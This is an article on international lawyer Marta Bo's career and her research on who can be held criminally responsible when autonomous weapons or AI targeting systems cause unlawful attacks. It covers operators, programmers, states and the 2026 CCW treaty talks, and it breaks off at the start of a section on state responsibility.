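# Marta Bo's career and her work on criminal responsibility for war crimes involving autonomous weapons

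## Marta Bo's career from piracy law to military AI

Marta Bo is an international criminal lawyer who studies war crimes and the military use of AI. Since 2018, her central question has been whom a court can punish when a weapon or targeting system that uses AI causes an unlawful attack. Before 2018, she wrote mainly about piracy and about the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Bo is a senior researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international and European law in The Hague, and an associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armed conflict and arms control.

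### Piracy and the International Criminal Court

Bo studied law at the University of Bologna, where she took a master's degree, and then specialised in public international law with an LL.M. at Leiden. She completed her doctorate at the University of Genoa in 2015 with a thesis on human rights violations in the arrest and prosecution of pirates, according to her Asser Institute staff profile, *Dr Marta Bo LL.M.* As a doctoral student, she taught international law at Genoa and was a visiting researcher in Amsterdam. She also held a visiting fellowship at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, according to an early byline on *Marta Bo*, her author page on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

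She is a qualified lawyer and has worked at the ICC and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN set up to try crimes from the Yugoslav wars. Neither the Asser profile nor a similar page from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, *Marta Bo*, gives dates or job titles for her tribunal work, so it is unclear whether she did it before, during or after her doctorate.

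Piracy raises awkward questions about who may arrest and try suspects, because the crime happens on the high seas and the navy that catches them often belongs to a different state from the court that tries them. Both were true in the case of the MV Montecristo, an Italian-flagged bulk carrier that pirates hijacked on 10 October 2011, about 620 miles east of the Somali coast. A British ship on a NATO counter-piracy operation captured the suspects and handed them to an Italian warship, according to CHO's *New Article on the MV Montecristo Trial* (2015). Italy then prosecuted them in its first piracy case.

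Bo's article on the case, *The Interplay Between International Law and National Law* (2015), concerns the legal basis for holding these men. Bo doubted that the definition of piracy in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the main treaty on the subject, was enough by itself. Detention needs a legal basis that meets the requirements of legal certainty, and she found the convention's piracy provisions weak and ambiguous. She had the same doubt about "pre-transfer arrest", when one state holds suspects until another takes them over. So she agreed with only part of the decision by Italy's Court of Cassation. She thought the court was right to assert jurisdiction over the pirates arrested on the Montecristo itself, but its reasoning seemed flawed to her for the others, whom the British unit had captured on the pirates' mother ship and then transferred to Italy.

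A year earlier Bo had written about Libya. The UN Security Council had referred the situation there to the ICC, which wanted to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the fallen ruler. Libya wanted to try him at home. Under the principle of complementarity, the ICC takes a case only if the state concerned is unwilling or unable to pursue the same case genuinely. The judges rejected Libya's challenge because they found the country unable to do so.

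In *The Situation in Libya and the ICC's Understanding of Complementarity* (2014), Bo criticised the rulings for leaving the "same case" test unclear. The Pre-Trial Chamber had compared the offences under investigation, while the Appeals Chamber went back to comparing incidents, to be consistent with earlier decisions, and then left the comparison to be worked out case by case. Bo argued that this undermined the certainty the Appeals Chamber was trying to create. She also criticised deference to the Security Council, which had sent the Court the case, and thought that the choice of "inability" over "unwillingness" as the ground for keeping Gaddafi's case could be evidence of it.

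Bo continued to comment on the ICC after she began researching weapons. When its judges acquitted Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Ivory Coast, in January 2019, she told Agence France-Presse that a criminal court should not be judged by its conviction rate (Asser Institute, 2019).

Bo also trains judges. She sits on the board of the Antonio Cassese Initiative, which sends lawyers to share their expertise with judges and prosecutors in countries where the justice system is under strain, and runs its joint training project with the Asser Institute. In July 2023 she organised a week in The Hague on international and transnational crimes in Africa, according to the University of Amsterdam's record of her activities. In May 2024 she moderated two days of seminars for 20 magistrates and staff of Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court that deals with crimes from that country's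 civil war. The International Nuremberg Principles Academy's *Online Seminars for Staff Members and Magistrates* (2024) lists war crimes and modes of liability among the topics. A mode of liability is a legal basis for holding a person responsible for a crime, such as committing it or failing to control subordinates who did. Much of Bo's writing on weapons is about which modes of liability can still apply when a machine has picked the target.

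### The Geneva project on autonomous weapons

In July 2018 Bo joined "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and War Crimes", a four-year project at the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies in Geneva. Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law at the institute, led the project, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded it.

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armed conflicts may be fought and binds mainly the states and other parties fighting them, while international criminal law (ICL) punishes individuals. A state can therefore be responsible for an attack that breaks IHL even if no individual has committed a crime. The two most relevant treaties are Additional Protocol I (AP I) and the Rome Statute. AP I, from 1977, protects civilians in international armed conflicts and lists certain unlawful attacks as grave breaches. The Rome Statute created the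 ICC and defines the crimes it can try.

To convict someone, a court must find both the actus reus (the conduct and any consequence that the crime's definition requires) and the mens rea (the required state of mind). In a 2018 article for the Graduate Institute, Bo explained how demanding the mental element is. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and its crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack. Additional Protocol I requires that the perpetrator act wilfully. Its grave breaches include launching an indiscriminate attack, which strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction.

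An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose a commander activates one against enemy vehicles and it hits a bus full of civilians. The commander did not intend that and may not have known it would happen. Lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when an attack is unlawful but no court can convict anyone for it, because neither the commander nor anyone else meets the conditions for punishment.

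The project focused on users of AWS and on operators who share targeting decisions with a machine. A prosecution must prove both criminal intent and a causal link between the person's conduct and the harm. According to the Graduate Institute's project page, the risk of a responsibility gap is greatest for these two groups because both elements are likely to be missing.

Many writers had looked to command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes commanders for crimes their subordinates commit. Bo argued in the 2018 article that lawyers should first settle whether the person who used the weapon had committed a crime directly. Command responsibility applies only when a human subordinate has committed a crime. If the soldier who deployed the weapon lacked the required intent, the soldier has committed no crime, and the commander can't be held responsible under the doctrine either.

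She also asked how "human control" translates into mens rea. Diplomats at the UN talks on these weapons had already agreed that people must keep some control over the use of force. Many discussed this as "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how far people must be able to understand, direct and stop a weapon. Nobody had designed that standard for criminal trials, so a rule could satisfy the diplomats and still leave a prosecutor unable to prove what the operator knew.

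Bo and Abhimanyu Jain were the project's research associates for all four years. Alessandra Spadaro joined for six months and Victoria Priori for a year as research assistant. The team's ten-episode podcast, "Lethal Autonomous Weapons: 10 Things We Want to Know", began in July 2021 and was due to run until that December, according to the Geneva Academy's *New Podcast Series Hosted by Professor Gaeta* (2021). Members interviewed scientists, lawyers and ethicists. In a notice from the Asser Institute, Bo said she was most looking forward to the episode on meaningful human control, where she hoped to connect the idea to responsibility, "which has not yet been done".

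The project's main academic product was a special issue of the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, which Gaeta and Bo edited together. The team had planned an expert meeting in Geneva for 2020 but had to cancel it at the last moment because of the pandemic. Gaeta and Bo explain in their *Introduction* (2023) that they instead asked some of the experts to write articles on assigned topics. The contributors commented on each other's drafts in two online meetings, then met in person in Geneva in November 2022. Some of the discussants at that meeting had already reviewed the papers anonymously. The issue is dated 2023, although the introduction went online in January 2024.

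The editors did not impose a definition of AWS. No international treaty contains one, and they cite a study that found at least twelve in use. They asked contributors to examine how autonomy affects responsibility, whether the autonomy is in the weapon or in a decision-support system (DSS). A DSS is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the formal decision. The editors left aside whether AWS are lawful weapons.

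Bo's contribution deals with operators who fail to stop an unlawful attack. It followed her 2021 article in the same journal on the mental element of the crime of attacking civilians. Other contributors addressed questions hers leaves open. Antonio Coco examined how working with an AWS affects what its user perceives and believes, and whether the user could plead a mistake of fact. Spadaro tested the doctrine of superior responsibility, of which command responsibility is the military form. Thomas Weigend considered whether a court could hold the weapon itself criminally liable, as some scholars have proposed.

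Jain, a member of the editors' own team, argued that an attack on civilians does not violate IHL if it results from an honest and reasonable mistake. The editors, Gaeta and Bo, openly disagreed, writing in a footnote that the ban on attacking civilians has express exceptions and that mistake is not one of them. Error is also not among the excuses in the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. If Jain is right, a state whose AWS misidentifies a school could escape responsibility along with its soldiers, and the victims would have nobody to hold to account. On the editors' reading, the state is still responsible for the attack even if no individual is.

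Sources differ on when Bo's connection with Geneva ended. According to SIPRI's *Dr Marta Bo*, she completed a four-year postdoctoral post there in July 2022, which fits the project's dates. Her Asser profile and the Graduate Institute's page still list her at the institute, the first as a research fellow and the second as a postdoctoral researcher. One of her Opinio Juris bylines combines a Geneva fellowship with the SIPRI post, so she may have kept a looser affiliation for a while after the postdoc. Her more recent bylines on the blog omit Geneva, so the fellowship has probably lapsed.

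### Work in The Hague and Stockholm

Bo was already signing her work as an Asser Institute researcher in 2018, so the Hague and Geneva posts overlapped. In September 2020 the institute began a second project close to her subject, *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*. The Dutch Research Council funded the project, and Berenice Boutin led it until it ended in December 2024. It examined how AI can subtly reduce human agency in military decisions, and how designers and armed forces might protect that agency.

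Her role in the project was secondary. The Asser Institute's *Project Team* lists eight people as the research team and, separately, Bo and Jonathan Kwik as "associate researchers". It gives no dates for the role. The firmest date for her involvement is 12–13 October 2023, when she and Boutin organised the project's conference in The Hague.

Her author page on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog lists her as a member of SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, while SIPRI's own profile lists her under its broader Armament and Disarmament research area. Her SIPRI publications are mostly joint work on what the law requires of states and of the people who build and use military AI. They include a 2022 report on human responsibility for autonomous weapon systems, a 2025 report with Laura Bruun on bias in military AI and, most recently, *The military AI industry's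 involvement in armed conflict* (2026), also with Bruun. She also edits the international criminal law section of the *Leiden Journal of International Law*.

In 2026 Bo and her Asser colleague Taylor Kate Woodcock took part in the UN Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, a meeting of states and experts that followed a General Assembly resolution. The Asser Institute (2026) reported on 1 July that much of the discussion had been about DSS. Bo welcomed this as a broadening of a debate that had long been about AWS. She spoke about responsibility for war crimes, using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing drone footage, as her example. Afterwards, she and Woodcock listed topics for states to take further. They want more attention to uses of DSS before any targeting begins, such as threat analysis, since these could influence whether a state resorts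 to force. They also want states to clarify what extra precautions IHL requires of forces that use DSS, and to address the liability of the companies involved.

The same report mentions a "Compliance Risk Framework and Toolkit" for judging whether a military AI system is legally acceptable. Kwik and Bo developed it as part of another Asser project, ELSA Lab Defence. Kwik presented a toolkit to a military law centre in Brussels on 25 June 2026. This is almost certainly the same tool, because the slides, *Risks to IHL Compliance* (2026), link to the ELSA Lab area of the institute's extranet, although they do not name Bo.

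It responds to two problems. The first is that the rules of IHL are abstract, and the engineers who must turn them into specifications often have no legal training. The second is that whether a system complies also depends on where and how a force uses it. Kwik's example is a system that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which might still comply if a force used it only in a desert. A laboratory test cannot settle this, because the presence of civilians depends on where the system is used.

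The toolkit identifies the variables that bear on the general norms and groups them under headings such as environment, effects, interaction and safety. One variable is the delay between a weapon's impact and the moment its users can notice what it did. The toolkit explains how to evaluate each variable and how it relates to the others. Some pairs involve a trade-off, and some combinations are dangerous or critically dangerous. Kwik intends the toolkit for developers, commanders, operators and the officials who buy and evaluate systems, so that they all use the same vocabulary. Its purpose is compliance with IHL before an attack, and it does not deal with punishment afterwards. It could still matter in a trial, because a record of the risks a commander had reviewed would be evidence of what that commander knew.

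Kwik's slides listed the toolkit's open-access launch for the last quarter of 2026, and the Asser Institute still described it as forthcoming in July. There was no sign of a public release by early December 2026.

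## When an operator fails to stop an unlawful attack

In Bo's usual example, an armed force has programmed an AWS to attack military targets such as tanks, but during an attack the weapon targets a bus full of civilians. An operator supervising the weapon does not suspend the attack. Bo set out this case in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on Opinio Juris, and asked whether the operator has committed a war crime.

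In an earlier post, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), she wrote that using an AWS to kill civilians on purpose clearly falls under existing war crimes, but that reckless or negligent failures to stop an AWS are more likely. Some states and experts hold that IHL requires human supervision during an attack, at least where conditions are changing and hard to predict, so that someone can check the targets and call off an unlawful strike. Forces that follow this view will employ people whose main job is to intervene, but the weapons will sometimes be too fast for them to do so.

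### What the operator knew

Suppose for the moment that a court would treat a failure to stop the weapon in the same way as launching an attack. The verdict then depends on the operator's state of mind and on which treaty the court applies. Unlike the Rome Statute, AP I has no court of its own, so prosecutions for its grave breaches fall mainly to national courts, although the ICTY also drew on it in trials for attacks on civilians. These are the likely results:

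| The operator | Under AP I | Under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| wants the passengers to die | Guilty | Guilty |
| does not want the deaths but is virtually certain of them | Guilty | Guilty |
| sees a risk of hitting civilians, accepts it and lets the attack go on | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| does not notice the risk | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |

The treaties differ on the operator who knowingly takes a risk. The leading case on the meaning of "wilfully" in AP I is that of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the ICTY convicted in 2003 over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. The judges held that the word includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that they seem to have required intent only for the act of attacking. For the victims' civilian status, it was enough that the attacker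 "should have been aware" of it. Taken literally, those words come close to negligence, and a prosecutor might use them against an operator who never noticed the bus. The argument would probably fail, because the same judgment excludes negligence.

The Rome Statute is stricter. In 2014, ICC trial judges applied Article 30, the Statute's general rule on intent and knowledge, in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), they declined to extend liability to people who had merely foreseen or accepted a risk. Bo is a little more cautious, treating recklessness as excluded but reporting that opinions still differ on dolus eventualis. An operator who thinks "that may be a bus, and so be it" has dolus eventualis, while one who thinks "that may be a bus, but it will probably be fine" is reckless.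 It is hard to prove afterwards which thought someone had.

### Why a lower standard would still fail

Bo first proposed a lower mental standard than intent. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), she interpreted the war crime of attacking civilians to include dolus eventualis and recklessness. She argued that the intent standard excludes some plainly criminal conduct. For example, a person may go ahead with an AI-assisted attack knowing that it could hit a civilian target, and accept that. On a strict reading, the attack on the civilians is unintentional because they were not the aim of the operation.

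One worry about this proposal is that commanders who obeyed the law could go to prison if accepting any risk to civilians were a crime. Almost any attack near civilians carries some risk to them, and IHL allows incidental harm that is proportionate to the military advantage. Bo's wording partly avoids this problem because it concerns the risk that the target itself is civilian, rather than the risk that a strike on a real tank also injures people nearby.

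She then argued that the lower standard would help only in specific circumstances. In most situations where people and machines share targeting decisions, a prosecutor would be unable to prove even dolus eventualis. Both dolus eventualis and recklessness require the person to have actually perceived the risk. According to Bo, autonomy changes the "cognitive environment" in which people make these decisions, which affects the components of mens rea that a court has to find.

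An operator can fail to stop an unlawful attack because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to watch it too little. Law and the Future of War's *International Criminal Law and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists automation bias among Bo's research subjects. Suppose the operator's screen labels the bus as a tank. The system has been right every time that month, the operator has a few seconds to decide, and there are other weapons to watch. The operator may not look at the video at all, or may look and see what the label suggests. If the operator really believed the bus was a tank, the case for recklessness fails, because a person cannot consciously disregard a risk they did not perceive.

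Foreseeing that this attack may hit this bus requires much more than knowing that these systems sometimes make mistakes, which a prosecutor could argue every operator knows. If that general knowledge were enough, every use of an imperfect weapon would be reckless. The problem may also get worse as the technology improves, because operators have less reason to doubt a system that is rarely wrong. A crime of negligence would cover the inattentive operator, but neither treaty contains one for attacks on civilians.

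### The missing crime of indiscriminate attack

In the 2022 post, Bo listed three gaps in the law of war crimes: risk-taking, the uncertain status of omissions, and the lack of a separate crime of indiscriminate attack. All three predate AWS, but she argued that these weapons could make them worse.

The bus attack illustrates the problem with indiscriminate attacks because the weapon failed to tell civilians apart from a military target, although nobody had aimed at civilians. Bo thinks the use of autonomous weapons is more likely to break the rule against indiscriminate attacks than the rule against deliberately attacking civilians, but she adds that mistaken identification does not automatically breach either.

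AP I makes launching an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm, so the crime is really one of disproportionate attack. The Rome Statute has a similar crime. Neither treaty separately criminalises an attack that simply fails to distinguish civilians from military targets.

Courts have worked around this by prosecuting indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. The ICTY did so in Galić and in an earlier case against the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, and the ICC did the same in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader. Bo sees a difficulty with this solution because the two crimes involve different states of mind. Someone who attacks civilians directly has chosen them as the target, while someone who fires without choosing a target has usually taken a risk of hitting them.

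Gaeta is even more doubtful. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which guides its judges, requires that the perpetrator intended both to attack and to make civilians the object of the attack. She concludes that without intent to attack civilians, the Court can apparently prosecute an indiscriminate attack only if it was disproportionate and took place in an international armed conflict. The Ntaganda judgment is hard to reconcile with this, so it remains uncertain how the ICC would classify the attack on the bus.

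### Whether doing nothing can be a war crime

Bo dealt with omissions at length in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), her contribution to the special issue she edited with Gaeta. Both treaties describe unlawful attacks as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack, and an operator who sits and watches does neither in the ordinary sense. Failing to take precautions against harming civilians breaks IHL, but neither treaty makes that failure a crime in itself.

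Most national legal systems have a doctrine for such failures, called commission by omission. The Asser Institute (2023) explained it with the example of someone who sees a person drowning, could easily save them and chooses not to. The doctrine applies only to people with a legal duty to act, so the example fits a lifeguard better than an ordinary bystander. To apply the doctrine to an operator, a court would have to accept that an omission can count as an attack, and find that the operator had a duty to stop the weapon and could have done so.

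Article 86 of AP I offers a basis for treating omissions as attacks, because it obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to act. Since this obligation falls on states, a national court would still need either a clause in its criminal code that equates omissions with acts or a constitution that lets it rely on the treaty directly. The Rome Statute has no equivalent provision. Its drafters deleted a proposed one, and scholars disagree about whether the deletion excludes crimes by omission.

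A further obstacle at the ICC is that commission by omission normally applies to crimes that require a result, such as a death. AP I requires that the attack cause death or serious injury, but under the Rome Statute the crime of attacking civilians is complete once someone directs the attack, even if nobody is hurt. This usually makes a prosecutor's job easier, because there is no need to prove who died and why, but it makes commission by omission harder to apply to an operator who did nothing.

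Bo bases the duty to act on the precautions that IHL requires in an attack. Article 57 of AP I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The duty to verify applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which may leave out a junior operator. Bo relies more on the duty to suspend, which is generally thought to cover people who carry out an attack as well. She acknowledges that monitoring an AWS may not be the same as carrying out an attack. It is also debatable whether IHL binds individual soldiers directly, but most states' military manuals impose these duties on their forces.

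Criminal lawyers call a person with such a duty a guarantor, someone who must keep a source of danger under control. The source can be a thing, and Bo argues that an AWS is such a source. This gives her argument an advantage over command responsibility, which requires a guilty human subordinate.

Knut Dörmann, who wrote a commentary on the ICC's war crimes, argues more narrowly that failing to suspend an attack is a war crime only if it shows an intent to attack civilians. If he is right, the omission argument adds little at the ICC, because the prosecutor must prove intent anyway.

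### Why capacity leads to a treaty

A clear duty to stop an attack does not make an operator criminally responsible if they could not have carried it out. To stop the attack on the bus, the operator needs a working connection to the weapon, a way to abort the strike, enough information to recognise the bus and enough time to react. In the 2020 post, Bo quoted the IHL scholars Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, for whom the test is the "practical possibility" of taking precautions, regardless of a person's formal authority. If the weapon loses contact after launch, or strikes two seconds after choosing its target, the operator is not guilty of failing to stop it.

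A force that buys weapons nobody can recall therefore also protects its operators from prosecution for failing to recall them. To prevent this, Bo argues for a treaty obligation to keep AWS under human control. In the 2023 article she defined this control as the ability to supervise, intervene in and stop an attack, and called it necessary for criminal responsibility in at least some of the situations she expects.

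Bo first described how this might work in the 2020 post. States would accept a general obligation covering every stage of targeting, then use national military law and rules of engagement to turn it into specific duties for particular people. They would also make sure those people were able to perform their duties. Someone who neglected such a duty could be prosecuted if an unlawful attack followed. An operator who lacked the means to stop the weapon could not be prosecuted, because Bo thinks that would be unfair.

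The proposal helps more with the actus reus than with the mens rea. In 2020 Bo wrote that courts would find both causation and mens rea easier to assess in cases of omission. This is plausible for causation, since the main question becomes whether an order to stop would have worked. It is less convincing for mens rea, because an operator who does not notice the bus is just as unaware of the risk whether the conduct is classed as an act or an omission. Bo's 2021 article suggests that operators will usually fail to notice the risk. The treaty would help with mens rea only if "control" included enough time and information for operators to see the risk, which would make it harder for them to claim that they had not seen it.

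### Two challenges to Bo's approach

Gaeta maintains that the person who uses an AWS always performs the act of attack, even if an algorithm selected the target or the weapon hit something the user never intended. On this view, the person who activated the weapon launched the attack on the bus, so a prosecutor does not need a theory of omission to establish the actus reus.

Gaeta also describes a case in which an American court convicted a Tesla driver. The car was on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when it ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. In her reading, the automation made no difference because the driver still had to stay alert. The comparison with war crimes is limited, though, because a driver can commit vehicular manslaughter through negligence.

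If Gaeta is right, there is no gap for omissions by whoever activates the weapon. Bo's argument would still matter for a supervisor who takes over after someone else has activated it. It would also matter because criminal law generally requires the guilty state of mind to exist at the time of the criminal act. When the operator activated the weapon, they expected it to hit a tank, and the bus came into view only later. Bo's approach lets a court judge what the operator did after seeing the bus.

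A court might reach the same result by treating the whole attack as one continuing act. English judges did something similar in *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), where a man stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. No international court has had to decide whether this reasoning applies to an AWS.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, questions whether criminal law is the right tool. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that an AWS could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She wrote that nobody can be criminally liable without such wilful action, and proposed holding states responsible for the harm instead.

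Neither Crootof nor Bo wants to punish an operator who could not have prevented the attack. Crootof counts recklessness as wilful, so on her account an operator who saw the bus and disregarded the danger could still be criminally responsible. The two scholars differ mainly over the operator who never noticed the bus. Bo wants to change how forces supervise their weapons so that fewer operators end up in that position, while Crootof would look to the state for redress. Crootof describes this case more accurately under current law, and Bo's proposal depends on states agreeing to change that law.

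### The treaty talks after November 2026

The main forum for such a change is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of weapons. Its members have discussed AWS for more than a decade and have adopted a guiding principle that accountability for these weapons must be ensured under existing international law. The principle does not settle who would be responsible for the bus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus after three years of work. The report included elements for a future instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to a United Nations transcript.

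Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference instead agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

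Government experts are to report back in 2028, and the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while conceding that the glass could look half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

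The instrument's legal status matters for Bo's proposal because commission by omission requires a legal duty to act, and optional guidelines would not create one. States could still write duties of control into their own military law and rules of engagement without waiting for the CCW, as she suggested in 2020. Otherwise, an operator's duty to stop the attack on the bus will continue to rest on the existing rules on precautions, and no treaty will expressly require armed forces to use weapons that an operator can stop.

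## The responsibility of programmers, companies and states

In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver whose job was to take over if the software failed, was allegedly streaming television on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both Vasquez and Uber. Prosecutors dropped the criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019 and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

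*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), Bo's book chapter on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, opens with this case. She considers it typical of a tendency to blame the users of autonomous systems rather than their programmers. Yet some weapons leave the user little to do. Her example is the Kargu-2, a drone that may have been used in fighting in Libya in 2020 and that reportedly could attack without a data connection to its operator. If an operator had no way to call off the attack on the bus, a prosecutor might look instead at the people who built the weapon.

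Bo uses "programmer" to mean anyone who writes programs that give instructions to computers. She admits this is a simplification, because a real project also involves data labellers, component makers and often several companies. She asks whether a programmer could commit the crime directly, and leaves aside whether they could be guilty of helping someone else commit it.

### From "but for" to foreseeable risk

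The main difficulty in holding programmers responsible is proving causation. A programmer may finish the targeting software years before the attack and in another country. Many other people also affect the outcome, including those who label the data, the commander who decides where to use the weapon and the operator who watches it. Under AP I, a prosecutor must link the programmer's work to a death or serious injury, while under the Rome Statute the link must be to the attack itself. Bo thinks this difference matters little, because the gap in time and place exists either way.

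Courts in both common law and civil law countries usually start with the "but for" test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The test works well when one person shoots another at close range. It picks out too many people in the bus case, because the attack depended on the programmer, the engineer who built the camera and the official who signed the purchase order.

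Legal systems have narrowed the test in several ways, often based on what the defendant could foresee. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, someone accused of recklessness or negligence has caused a result only if it falls within the risk they knew or should have known about. Some German theories require that the defendant created or increased a risk that the law exists to prevent. Others require that conduct of that type generally produces such results, but they don't specify whose knowledge should be used to judge this. That matters for AI because a specialist in image recognition may foresee an error that would surprise most programmers.

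Another theory deals with causes that intervene between the conduct and the harm. It distinguishes those that arise by chance from those the defendant contributed to. If the operator failed to stop the attack because the programmer had never warned anyone about a known fault, the operator's failure would not break the causal link to the programmer.

International criminal law has little doctrine of its own on causation. Bo adds a limit from the literature on international crimes: people should answer only for dangers that come from their own activity and that they have the power to avoid. For programmers, these are the risks their job requires them to prevent. Someone who wrote the image-recognition code would answer for foreseeable recognition errors, but probably not for a confusing operator interface, because Bo thinks designing such interfaces falls outside a programmer's duties.

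Responsibility then depends heavily on how a company divides the work. If nobody's job includes checking whether the software can tell a bus from a tank, nobody has neglected a duty, and a badly organised company might protect its staff better than a well-organised one. A court could avoid this by considering what such a job normally involves instead of the duties listed in the contract. Bo leaves such questions to case-by-case analysis.

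Bo uses foreseeability and duty to define "meaningful human control" in terms a criminal court could apply. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had proposed that at least one person involved in designing or using an autonomous system must be able to understand its possible effects. In Bo's criminal-law version, a court can trace a crime back to a programmer who could foresee the risk of it and whose work included preventing that risk. If no such person exists, the weapon seems not to have been under meaningful human control. That is a good reason not to use the weapon, but a prosecutor would still have nobody to charge.

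A war crime also needs a connection with an armed conflict, but programmers write much military software in peacetime. Bo points out that they may write or upgrade it during a conflict too. She also suggests that their control can continue after they finish, because their decisions take effect when the weapon attacks. This second answer is less convincing, because if control lasted as long as the effects of the code, a programmer who left the company ten years ago would still control the weapon.

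### Four reasons a weapon might mistake a bus for a tank

Suppose investigators find that the weapon attacked the bus because its software classified the bus as a tank. Whether Bo would attribute the mistake to the programmer depends on what caused the misclassification.

Bo's clearest case is poor algorithm design, for example if a programmer wrote software to recognise tanks by size and heat alone. She thinks a mistake like this could, on its face, make the programmer criminally responsible. She recognises that IHL is hard to turn into code because its rules are open-ended and depend on context. Programmers are also less likely to know these rules than traffic rules, so they may need help from military lawyers and operators. Poor legal advice would presumably make a programmer harder to blame.

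The mistake might instead come from the training data, if someone labelled photographs of buses as tanks. Bo would not attribute this to the programmer, although someone else might be responsible. She assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of data to have a legal duty to check it. This is the least convincing of her four answers. Wrong labels are a familiar problem in machine learning, and Bo draws on a 2021 UN report, Arthur Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns*, which is largely about anticipating data failures in autonomous weapons. A programmer who never checked a sample of the labels has arguably ignored a foreseeable risk.

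An enemy could also have caused the mistake by feeding the weapon false data, or by adding small details to a scene that make the software misread it. Bo's answer then depends on whether the programmer could have foreseen this kind of attack and protected the weapon against it. Armed forces often interfere with navigation signals, so a programmer who did not protect the weapon against this would have a weak defence. The defence would be much stronger if the enemy had used a completely new technique.

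Finally, conditions on the battlefield may have changed since the programmer trained the software. The enemy might have started to disguise its armoured vehicles, for example. Bo calls this "data drift" and would generally not attribute the resulting mistakes to the programmer, because such changes are hard to foresee. A programmer can know that armies change their tactics without foreseeing that a particular change will lead the weapon to attack buses. Programmers would be more likely to be held responsible if they were still working on the weapon. Bo notes that they may have to update a system or adjust its target settings before or during an operation, and anyone doing that would know much more about the specific attack.

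### Negligence on the road and in war

Proving causation would still not be enough to convict the programmer. In the Tempe case, prosecutors could charge the driver because Arizona, like Germany, has a crime of negligent homicide, which covers people who cause a death through a risk they should have noticed but didn't. No war crime of attacking civilians covers a programmer who misses such a risk, just as none covers the inattentive operator. The same careless mistake in image-recognition code could therefore lead to a conviction if the code was in a car, but not if it was in a weapon.

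The two bodies of law differ because they have different purposes. Drivers and carmakers have no right to kill anyone, so it makes sense to punish them when their carelessness causes a death. IHL permits attacks that kill people, including some civilians, and war crimes law punishes only serious violations by people who were more than careless.

Bo accepts that negligence is not enough for criminal responsibility. She focuses on programmers who foresaw a risk and took it, which would be recklessness or dolus eventualis. One example would be a programmer who released software even though tests had shown that it often mistook buses for tanks. Bo argues that if courts required intent even then, they would rule out criminal responsibility for programmers in most of the cases she expects. A prosecutor might find it easier to prove that a programmer knew of the risk than that an operator did, because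 a programmer works for months and leaves test reports and emails, while an operator has a few seconds to decide and may leave no record of their thinking.

Bo also thinks programmers' criminal responsibility needs a limit, so she ties causation to a person's duties. Many people may have worked on the weapon, and under the "but for" test alone, almost all of them would count as having helped cause the attack.

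### When the state is responsible

A state may be responsible for the attack on the bus even if a court cannot convict any operator or programmer. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat state responsibility as the baseline for violations of IHL. It has two conditions. Someone's act or omission must breach an international obligation of the state, and the law must attribute that conduct to the state. It differs from individual criminal responsibility in several ways:

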